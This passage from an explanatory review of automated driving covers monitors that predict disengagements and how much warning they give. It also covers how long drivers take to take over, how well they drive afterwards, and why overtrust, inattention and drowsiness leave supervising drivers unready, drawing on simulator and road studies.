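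A monitor using only camera images predicted disengagements with 85.1% accuracy. Adding the car's motion and planned path raised this to 89.1%. Seven seconds ahead, the combined monitor still predicted over 86% of disengagements, with a false positive rate below 15%. Part of the warning came from the car's own behaviour, as on average it began to brake more and more strongly about six seconds before a disengagement.

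Seven seconds is longer than any lead time in the simulator studies except perhaps SelfOracle's, but it is the time before a disengagement rather than a crash, and many disengagements would not have ended in a crash. The 15% false positive rate is also a serious problem, because even one check every ten seconds would produce 54 false alarms an hour. Kuhn's test data contained as many disengagements as uneventful stretches, whereas on the road uneventful stretches are far more common.

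Newer data from privately owned cars are less encouraging. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 162 hours of driving with Level 2 systems in everyday traffic, including 1,793 takeovers. The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model can use the driver's steering and pedal inputs to detect that a takeover is starting. In the second, it must predict the takeover before the driver does anything, without using those inputs. On the second task, every model tested did little better than chance, given the overall frequency of takeovers.

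The difference between the two tasks affects how to interpret claims about prediction, because a model whose input shows the driver's foot moving to the brake may appear to predict a takeover when it has only detected its beginning. Danger may still be predictable despite the poor result on the second task, since many takeovers in everyday driving probably have nothing to do with danger. When a driver takes over to leave the motorway, for example, there is no hazard for a model to detect.

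Some takeovers have a measurable warning sign. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined situations on real roads in which a car was closing in on the vehicle ahead, and measured how much faster that vehicle was growing in the driver's view than a standard car-following model would predict. For every additional 0.01 per second of this excess, the odds that the automation would disengage in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. The main analysis excluded cases in which the driver had touched the controls in the three seconds before the closing began. The sign indicates only danger, since the road and the vehicle ahead can both be entirely familiar. A quarter of a second is also far too short to be useful lead time.

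### How much warning is enough

Nearly all of these monitors give too little warning for a handover, since even an average takeover and the manoeuvre after it take about 8 seconds. Lead times of three or four seconds are more useful for automatic braking. If a car travelling at 130 km/h brakes for a stationary obstacle as soon as the alarm sounds, a lead time of 4.2 seconds requires a deceleration of 4.3 m/s², which is moderately hard braking. A lead time of 2.8 seconds requires 6.4 m/s², and one of 1.1 seconds requires 16.4 m/s², about twice what tyres can achieve on dry asphalt.

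Designing around a median lead time is as risky as designing around an average takeover time. The median may also leave out failures that the monitor missed. In the junction test, the autoencoder's 3.7 seconds looked better than the 2.8 seconds of the monitor trained on collisions, but the autoencoder gave no warning of 17 of the 99 collisions. A longer lead time is also not always a sign of a better monitor, because a monitor that sounded continuously would detect every failure and have the longest lead time. This problem may have affected the motorway test. The median lead time there was 4.2 seconds, but Cheng and colleagues labelled frames as dangerous only in the last three seconds before a collision, so at least half of the warnings began on frames they had labelled safe.

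A more useful measure is the share of all failures that trigger an alarm at least a set time in advance, at a stated number of false alarms per hour. The time needed depends on the response, perhaps 8 seconds or more for a handover and 4 for braking. Wang and colleagues include both false alarms per hour and warning time in their benchmark's measures, which should make future results easier to compare.

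Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a lot of driving. If false alarms occur independently, a tester needs about three hours without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per hour. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a false alarm, nearly twice as much driving as the BATON benchmark contains. The test driving also has to cover the roads and weather in which people will use the car, since a monitor that raises no false alarms on a sunny test track may raise them constantly in fog.

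The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the alarm does. If it only makes the car ease off the accelerator, a false alarm every hour or so may be tolerable. The same rate would be too high for an alarm that makes a driver stop reading and take the wheel, and far too high for one that brakes hard in front of other traffic. It therefore makes sense to give a monitor several thresholds, with a low one for slowing down and higher ones for more disruptive responses. Unfamiliarity alone should normally only slow the car, while hard braking should require evidence that a collision is likely.

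## How long drivers take to take over, and how well they then drive

Experiments usually find average takeover times of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, but the slowest driver in one experiment took nearly 26. The times depend on what the researchers measured, what the driver was doing and how urgent the request seemed. A driver can also respond quickly but poorly, by swerving without checking the next lane.

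### What researchers measure

Researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request or, if the car fails without issuing one, from when the hazard comes into view. They disagree about when it ends. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers. Of these, 30 stopped timing when the automation switched off, 25 at the driver's first manoeuvre, and 14 when a hand reached the wheel or a foot reached the pedal.

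Even studies that measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input use different thresholds for that input. The most common are 2 degrees of steering and 10% of brake pedal travel, but Cao and colleagues found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and brake thresholds from 0.036% to 10%. A turn of 0.25 degrees may only be a hand settling on the wheel, whereas a driver who has turned it 10 degrees is well into a manoeuvre. The same swerve would therefore be recorded as a shorter takeover time in a study with a lower steering threshold.

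How quickly and safely drivers take over also depends on which control switches off the automation. In *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025), 30 drivers in a simulator were travelling at 110 km/h and had 5 seconds to avoid two crashed cars. A third could take over only with the pedals, a third only with a button and a third only by steering. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, while the button gave the slowest and left the shortest time to collision. Pressing a button adds a step before the driver can respond to the hazard.

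### What makes takeovers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of results, with 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviews 36 simulator studies, in which three quarters of the average takeover times were between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds.

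Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate the effect of a single factor. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the average takeover time.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s |
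| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound or vibration, compared with a visual message alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert are the least certain, because each rests on five or fewer studies.

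Takeover time increases most when drivers are given more time, because they use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. They act faster when they have to. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. The 2.72-second average reflects both, so it doesn't measure how fast people can respond, and a design that lowers it is not necessarily safer.

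Motivation may also explain why age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 and 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may drive more cautiously or get less absorbed in other tasks. Hardly any of this research covers drivers over 80.

Several factors can act at once. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. In the baseline case, a Level 3 driver looking at a fixed screen on an otherwise empty road receives an urgent request with a sound, and the predicted average is 2.15 seconds. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, having to allow for other road users by 1.20, and low urgency by 1.59. With all three, the predicted average is about 5.2 seconds, almost twice the overall figure.

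*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, supports the earlier finding about devices. It found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind lengthen takeover time, and lengthen it more when they also occupy the hands. A video on the dashboard is therefore a better choice than the same video on a handheld phone.

The evidence on alerts is less consistent. Pooled results from 51 studies link alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter, a much larger effect than Zhang and colleagues found. They also link urgent requests to slower takeovers and heavy traffic to faster ones, the reverse of the earlier results. Comparisons between experiments can easily go wrong in this way, because an experiment with heavy traffic may also differ in its drivers, tasks and hazards. The comparisons within experiments are more trustworthy on these points.

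### An urgent request and an unhurried one

A commonly used time budget of 7 seconds is based in large part on a BMW simulator experiment that Gold, Damböck and colleagues describe in *Take over!* (2013). They recruited 32 BMW employees aged 19 to 57, with an average age of about 28, and analysed data from 28 of them. The simulated car travelled at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway while participants did a visual search task on a screen. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no supervision unless it issued a takeover request.

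After about 15 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the road. A tone sounded at the same moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach the crash. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without an alert. The table combines the experiment's results with its average takeover times, as listed in Liang and colleagues' review.

| Measure (average) | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
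|---|---|---|
| First braking input | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering input | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Takeover time (whichever input came first) | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left after that input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers spent about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting, which left the other 1.2 seconds for the manoeuvre. They still drove roughly, with a peak acceleration from braking and cornering combined that averaged 6.8 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip on dry asphalt. With 5 seconds, three drivers did something drastic and unnecessary, such as stopping completely or swerving onto the hard shoulder.

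Lack of time explains only part of this. After automated driving, people with the 7-second budget had 4.1 seconds left when they first acted. Manual drivers who saw the crash 5 seconds ahead had about 3.8 seconds left, yet their peak acceleration was half as high. They had been watching the road, so they probably knew more about what was around them. The comparison is tentative because the manual group with 5 seconds had only five drivers with usable data, and this calculation excludes one of them as an outlier.

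Few of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. Nobody hit anything in the middle lane because Gold and colleagues had kept it clear, but they warn that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to collisions with either time budget.

Most requests in everyday driving will be less urgent than this. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied how drivers resumed control with no emergency ahead. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a distracting task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and the distracting task made them slower. At 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

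The slowest driver in that experiment might well have taken over within 5 seconds if there had been a crash ahead. The long times are still relevant, because a Level 3 car often has to request a takeover when the driver can see nothing wrong, for instance before a motorway exit or when the system has lost a sensor. Designers can't assume that drivers will respond to those requests as quickly as they would in an emergency.

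### Why an average hides the slowest drivers

Some drivers take much longer than the rest to take over, which pulls the mean takeover time above the median. In the 14 studies where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two, the mean was about 12% higher.

The spread in takeover times matters more than this gap. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading before a low-urgency request took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If the individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed response times, the percentiles are roughly as follows.

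| Share of drivers who have taken over | Time since the request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 s |
| 95% | 7.8 s |
| 99% | 10.3 s |
| 99.9% | 14.0 s |

If a designer allowed 4.33 seconds, more than four in ten drivers would not have enough time. The ten-second wait in the United Nations rules would still be too short for about one in a hundred, even though these drivers were awake and taking part in an experiment.

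Conditions that raise the mean takeover time usually also widen the spread. Across the studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Using a handheld phone therefore probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the average of 1.33 seconds.

The published averages also leave out drivers who never react before the car hits the obstacle, because they have no takeover time to record. Excluding everyone who needed longer than the time budget makes short budgets look better than they are.

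Small samples also tend to miss the slowest drivers. An experiment with 30 people has only a 26% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1%. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their analysis can't establish what time budget is safe or how likely a crash is.

### How well people drive afterwards

After the first deliberate input, the driver may still be steering unsteadily or working out where the other vehicles are. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* measured how long this lasts. Steering variability kept changing until about 8 seconds after the takeover, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds. The average warning in earlier experiments was about 6 seconds, so many drivers would have reached the hazard before their steering settled.

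Other estimates are longer. Schwarz, discussing when a car should issue its request, cites data suggesting that drivers may take around 15 seconds to regain control after highly automated driving and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. The figures differ widely partly because researchers have no agreed test of when driving has become stable. A few seconds of slight weaving may do no harm on a straight, empty road but is dangerous in a narrow lane through roadworks.

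Researchers most often judge the quality of driving after a takeover by lane position. They usually calculate its standard deviation, which rises as the car wanders more from side to side. Cao and colleagues found this measure in 19 of the 71 papers they reviewed. Some studies instead count how often the car leaves its lane. In one study described by Soares and colleagues, 70% of lane departures happened after drivers had been doing another task, and departures were more common on curves than on straight roads.

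For a hazard ahead, the usual measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the lowest value the time to collision reaches during the takeover. A higher value normally means a safer takeover. But a driver who panics and brakes as hard as possible can score well, even if the car behind has no room to stop. Researchers therefore also need a measure of how harshly the driver reacted, such as the peak acceleration that Gold and colleagues used.

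Crash rates are the most direct measure of how well people drive after taking over, but they are the least commonly reported. Only 8 of the 36 studies that Soares and colleagues reviewed included them. Four of these had no crashes. In the other four, crash rates ranged from 0 to 60%, depending on the time budget, the driver's task and where the driver had been looking. In one experiment, people who had paid little attention to the road crashed in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for those who had watched it more.

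These percentages don't predict how often real takeovers will end in a crash, because researchers choose how hard to make the scenario. Karimi and colleagues, for example, chose a 5-second budget partly because earlier work had shown it led to few collisions. Crash rates are useful for comparing two designs in the same scenario, if the scenario is hard enough to cause some crashes.

Faster takeovers are often lower in quality. When the drivers in the BMW simulator had less time, they acted sooner, braked more and checked their mirrors less. A designer who picks the alert with the shortest takeover time could end up with one that startles drivers into braking before they have looked.

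### Fixed time budgets

Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments that tested fixed time budgets, with suggested values from 5 to 15 seconds. The table shows seven of these experiments.

| Speed | Budgets tested | Mean takeover time for each budget | Suggested budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | at least 8 s |
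| 72 km/h | 2, 5, 8 s | not reported | 5 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5, 7.5 s | 2.07, 1.91 s | 7.5 s |
| 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
| 110 km/h | 4, 8 s | 2.28, 2.80 s | 8 s |
| 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | at least 7 s |

In 8 of the 11 experiments, the suggested time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Such a result can show that 7 seconds is better than 4, for example, but not that 7 is enough. It also makes the average takeover buffer of 6 seconds used in the earlier calculations less reliable. Liang and colleagues derived that figure by subtracting takeover times from these suggested budgets, so it partly reflects which budgets researchers happened to test.

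Seven seconds may not be enough. Gold and colleagues still saw harsh manoeuvres when drivers had that long, and Liang and colleagues cite a report by Eriksson and Stanton that 7 seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

A time budget of 10 seconds has better support. One experiment tested six budgets between 3 and 60 seconds, and the crash probability levelled off near zero above 10 seconds. The experiment is unusually informative because it tested budgets well above 10 seconds and included drivers who were napping when asked to take over. However, it used a basic simulator, and Soares and colleagues found that simpler experiments in such simulators tend to produce shorter takeover times and fewer crashes.

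A budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future experiments to measure, that outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. Too little time leads to crashes and harsh manoeuvres, while too much makes the handover inefficient and less comfortable without making it any safer. The main danger of a long budget is that a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

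People also differ in what they consider too long. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Speed matters as well. In another experiment, 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. These differences are the main argument for adapting the time budget to the driver and the situation. If a system has to use one fixed value, too long is safer than too short, provided the car can detect the problem that early and explains why it is asking the driver to take over.

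### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, because researchers can't safely stage a near-crash with a distracted driver on a public road. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car.

Simulator studies could overstate or understate how long drivers take to take over. People in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them, so they may be slower to put down a game. They also know they are in an experiment and have often practised the takeover, so they may be waiting for something to happen, unlike an owner on the two-hundredth uneventful commute. Zhang and colleagues consider simulators more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its exact size. A simulator study can show that holding a phone slows people down, but it can't establish whether a particular car should allow 8 seconds or 12.

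Drivers appear to take over much faster on real roads. Liang and colleagues analyzed 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported for their test vehicles. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

But a test driver's job is to watch the road and step in, so test drivers normally look ahead and keep their empty hands near the wheel. They have also taken over many times before and know which situations the software handles badly. In the meta-analysis, one previous takeover shortened takeover time by 1.00 second, and being able to anticipate the request shortened it by 0.54 seconds. Subtracting both from 2.72 seconds leaves 1.18, close to the test drivers' average of 1.14. The match is partly luck, since the effects won't simply add up, but it shows that practice and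 expectation could account for most of the difference. The test drivers' average is a reasonable guide to how fast a trained safety driver responds, but it is far too optimistic for an owner who has been reading.

Road studies with other drivers are more relevant. In one, people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, in a task designed to resemble part of Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study. The distribution of their takeover times correlated strongly with the one from the simulator. This supports using simulators, although the correlation could be strong even if drivers were consistently faster in one setting. The Tesla drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, as Level 2 requires.

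Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023, *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*) studied non-critical takeovers in real traffic using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automation. Liang and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that takeover times are skewed to the right, so the long tail of slow takeovers also appears outside simulators.

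A large set of takeover times from owners using Level 3 cars on ordinary journeys is still missing. It would need to be large because very slow takeovers are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 lasts longer than ten seconds, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 independent takeovers, none of them over that limit. The data would also have to include every request that the driver never answered.

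## Why drivers are often not ready

Automation itself causes many slow or clumsy takeovers. Someone who has been driving by hand for half an hour has been watching the road and knows roughly what is behind the car, while someone who has spent that time sitting in an automated car may not know what is ahead or behind. Psychologists understood this problem long before automated cars went on sale.

### Bainbridge's argument

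Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why operators of industrial plants are often not ready to take over, with some examples from aircraft. Designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, check that the automation works, and take over when it doesn't. As the automation improves, failures become rarer, so the operator has less reason to watch and fewer chances to practise. But a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, and controlling the process then requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so seldom have to step in.

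Automation can also hide a worsening fault. A controller that keeps correcting for the fault makes everything look normal until it can correct no further. In a car, automatic steering might compensate for a slowly deflating tyre, and the driver would feel nothing wrong until late.

Interventions do become rarer as driving systems improve. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested Level 2 systems in heavy traffic. It recorded a notable event, such as poor lane centring, about every 7 minutes with systems that required hands on the wheel and every 20 minutes with hands-free ones. This doesn't make the hands-free cars more dangerous, even if their drivers pay less attention, because two quantities matter:

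missed interventions per hour = interventions needed per hour × share the driver misses

Suppose every event needed an intervention, and drivers missed 1% of them with their hands on the wheel and 2% with their hands off. The hands-on cars would have 0.09 missed interventions an hour and the hands-free cars 0.06. Bainbridge's argument concerns the share of interventions that people miss, and better automation can raise that share while reducing the total number missed.

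The remaining cases are not clearly harder for a driver. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reviews 749 safety-critical takeovers on real roads. In 97 of them, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match it. An attentive person can easily see a car ahead in the lane, so a case the software can't handle may be easy for a human. The difficulty for the driver comes mostly from surprise and lack of time.

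### Attention on long, uneventful drives

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A road offers more to look at than a control panel, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to drivers, but they do look away a great deal.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. In one, the researchers told 30 people to supervise a car that drove itself behind another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 km/h, and gave them no reminders. Everyone looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at some point, and 11 people looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds. In the longest lapse, a driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel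 for 39.6 seconds. These figures cover the whole drive, so they don't show whether attention declined over time.

Some evidence suggests that drivers become less attentive over weeks of use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, to three groups totalling 29 drivers for a month each. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than without it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that in two groups of ten drivers each, the odds of distraction or of taking both hands off the wheel were higher in the second fortnight than in the first. The remaining nine drivers were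 already highly distracted at the start.

People new to a Level 2 system may behave differently from experienced users. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* describes an experiment in which partial automation increased drivers' workload, perhaps because they were paying more attention to the road than when driving manually. A short experiment with beginners could therefore make supervision look safer than it is after a month of use.

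Attention reminders reduce long glances away from the road. In their next experiment, Victor and colleagues warned 16 drivers whenever they looked away for too long. The typical share of off-road glances lasting more than 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%, and nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds. These drivers had also read a two-page manual stressing their responsibility, which may account for some of the improvement.

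### Losing track of the traffic

Bainbridge notes that plant operators may come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has to act at once can use only the little information available at that moment. A driver who looks up from a book has the same problem, because there are only seconds to find out what is in the next lane.

Drivers have more to find out in dense traffic. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

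*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a simulator study in which drivers met hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. They reacted later with hands-free Level 2 automation than when driving by hand, and had less time left before a collision. When driving by hand, most people acted ahead of the hazard. The researchers found only one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, which they think may be due to chance.

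There is good evidence that drivers supervising automation respond later to hazards, but they looked at the hazards about as soon as usual. The automation seems to have affected how they acted on what they saw.

### Not knowing whether the automation is on

A driver who wrongly believes the automation is steering will not steer when the car needs it. This mode confusion arises easily because cars differ in what switches the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares four systems. When the driver adjusted the steering within the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on, but General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped lane centring. A driver used to a Ford could nudge a Tesla's wheel and wrongly expect Autopilot to keep steering.

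Tesla drivers interviewed in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described switching the system off by accident. One found this hard to avoid when moving the wheel to prove that their hands were on it. Some drivers may not know that they have touched the controls. In the first Volvo experiment, two of the six people who steered around an obstacle were unaware afterwards that they had done so.

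This evidence shows how confusion can arise, but interviews and two surprised drivers can't show how often it does or how many crashes it causes.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Too much trust is the best-documented reason, largely because of how the Volvo drives ended. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed either a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag in the lane. In the first experiment, the test car braked by itself. For the other 76 drivers, it neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of them (28%) crashed.

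| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | Car | 15 | 5 |

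The 30-minute classroom training included a video about an obstacle that the system would not detect, but 16 of the 60 people who took it still crashed. The differences between the groups are too small to show that any combination worked better than another. Because only 76 drivers took part, the true crash rate for this set-up could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) timed the reactions of the same 76 drivers from recordings. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle and reappeared about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. At 70 km/h, a driver who braked hard (8 m/s²) within 1.8 seconds of its reappearance could still have stopped in time. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last 2 seconds. Of those who crashed, none braked,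 about half never steered, and a third never put their hands on the wheel.

Requiring hands on the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training without it. Pipkorn and colleagues also found no reliable difference in when the two groups began to steer. Holding the wheel might still help in other situations, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

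After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. High-trust drivers typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. Crashing may have affected participants' ratings, so the link doesn't prove that trust caused the crashes.

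### Why looking is not enough

To respond, a driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car will not deal with it, and brake or steer. A camera can track where a driver is looking but not what the driver expects the car to do. Most of the drivers who crashed after classroom training said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One said they had at first thought the car might handle it.

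Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies to driving. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what a person will sense, and a mismatch prompts the person either to act or to change the prediction. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches it. Someone driving by hand expects to keep a safe gap, so an obstacle that grows quickly creates a mismatch, and the person brakes. Someone who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to grow for a while first. The mismatch appears only when the car fails to brake, and by then it may be too late to respond.

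This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it against other explanations. Ten of the 21 people who crashed said they hadn't noticed the obstacle before the lead vehicle swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it was visible. Some of them may simply not have registered it.

The drivers who crashed may also have been less involved in the drive from the start. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson) found three warning signs in drivers' earlier behaviour: looking at the road too little, staring at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. A rule combining all three very accurately identified the drivers who crashed, but it was based on only 21 crashes and needs testing on other drivers.

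The test may have inflated the crash rate. Participants knew they were in an experiment, a safety driver sat in the back, and a bag or a balloon is not very frightening. Two people chose not to intervene. The rate could also be too low, because these drivers had only half an hour to build up trust in the car, while an owner may have had a year. The result is good evidence that watching the road doesn't guarantee a response, but the 28% is not an estimate for public roads.

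### What owners do in daily driving

Hands-free systems are now common. Mixon (2026) reports in *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* that 1.22 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles have BlueCruise.

Many owners trust such cars more than they should. IIHS surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three Level 2 systems, all of which require constant supervision. *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (Automotive Fleet, 2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024) reports that users of all three said they were more likely to do other things with the system on. The survey can't show whether Super Cruise makes people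 overconfident or appeals to people who already are. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* notes that most users who had received attention reminders found them helpful, so annoyance is a weak reason to leave reminders out.

Recordings from everyday driving avoid the problems of self-report. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, some of which employees drove to work. Drivers took longer glances at things inside the car when lane centring was on, but they shortened these glances as speed increased, so they were still adjusting to the risk.

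The 2026 study of takeovers on real roads gives a more favourable picture of drivers. It covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using Level 2 systems, though not specifically hands-free ones. In about two thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, evidently having noticed something for themselves. But when the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead as the system disengaged, the time to collision usually reached a lower minimum in the five seconds afterwards than in the five before, partly because braking takes time.

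However, a collection of takeovers leaves out every time a driver should have acted and didn't. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who run openpilot, the open-source driving system, and who probably know more about its weaknesses than most owners do. None of these sources measures how often owners of hands-free cars miss a hazard in daily use, which is the figure a designer would most like to have.

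### Drowsiness and waking up

Supervising a car that needs no help can put people to sleep. In the first Volvo experiment, 3 of the 30 drivers reported extreme sleepiness within half an hour, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. After the car stopped by itself, the researchers asked this driver to press the brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator. Of the 76 drivers who had reminders, 2 reported extreme sleepiness and none fell asleep. These numbers are too small to show that the reminders made the difference.

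Grogginess after waking, which sleep researchers call sleep inertia, can slow a person down and lead to mistakes like that one, though a single driver's case only illustrates the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had closed their eyes took over more slowly, but closing one's eyes is not the same as sleeping. Designers have good reason to keep the fallback user awake, but these findings give them little basis for deciding how many seconds a waking driver needs.

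### Practice and training

Bainbridge's point about lost skill comes from plants where experienced operators could move a process smoothly to a new setting, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine judgements of timing and force, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. This is probably a smaller problem for drivers now, because most still drive by hand on many roads, but it would become more serious if automation took over nearly all of their driving.

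Practising takeovers helps. In the results Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers responded about a second faster on their second takeover. Experiencing the system's limits may also keep drivers from trusting it too much. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people make five simulated commutes with a hands-free Level 2 system that monitored their gaze. For 22 of them, the system worked perfectly until the end of the last drive, when it failed to react to a construction barrier and gave no warning. Two of the 22 hit the barrier, and six others came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

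The other 23 drivers received five takeover requests on every drive before meeting the same failure. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that this experience lowered the drivers' trust, kept them monitoring and improved how they intervened. The effect on trust is less certain, because these drivers already reported lower trust before their first drive.

Experiencing one failure doesn't always prepare people for another. The 16 drivers in the second Volvo experiment had felt their car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before they met the garbage bag. Six of them did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag.

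Classroom training seems less effective than practice. Bainbridge warned that people taught theory without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it, and the crashes after the Volvo classes are consistent with that. Making the automation fail more often on purpose is not a good substitute for training, since operators would stop trusting it. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice in a simulator. For a car owner, the equivalent might be driving by hand for part of each week and rehearsing takeover requests on a quiet road.

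### What changes at Level 3

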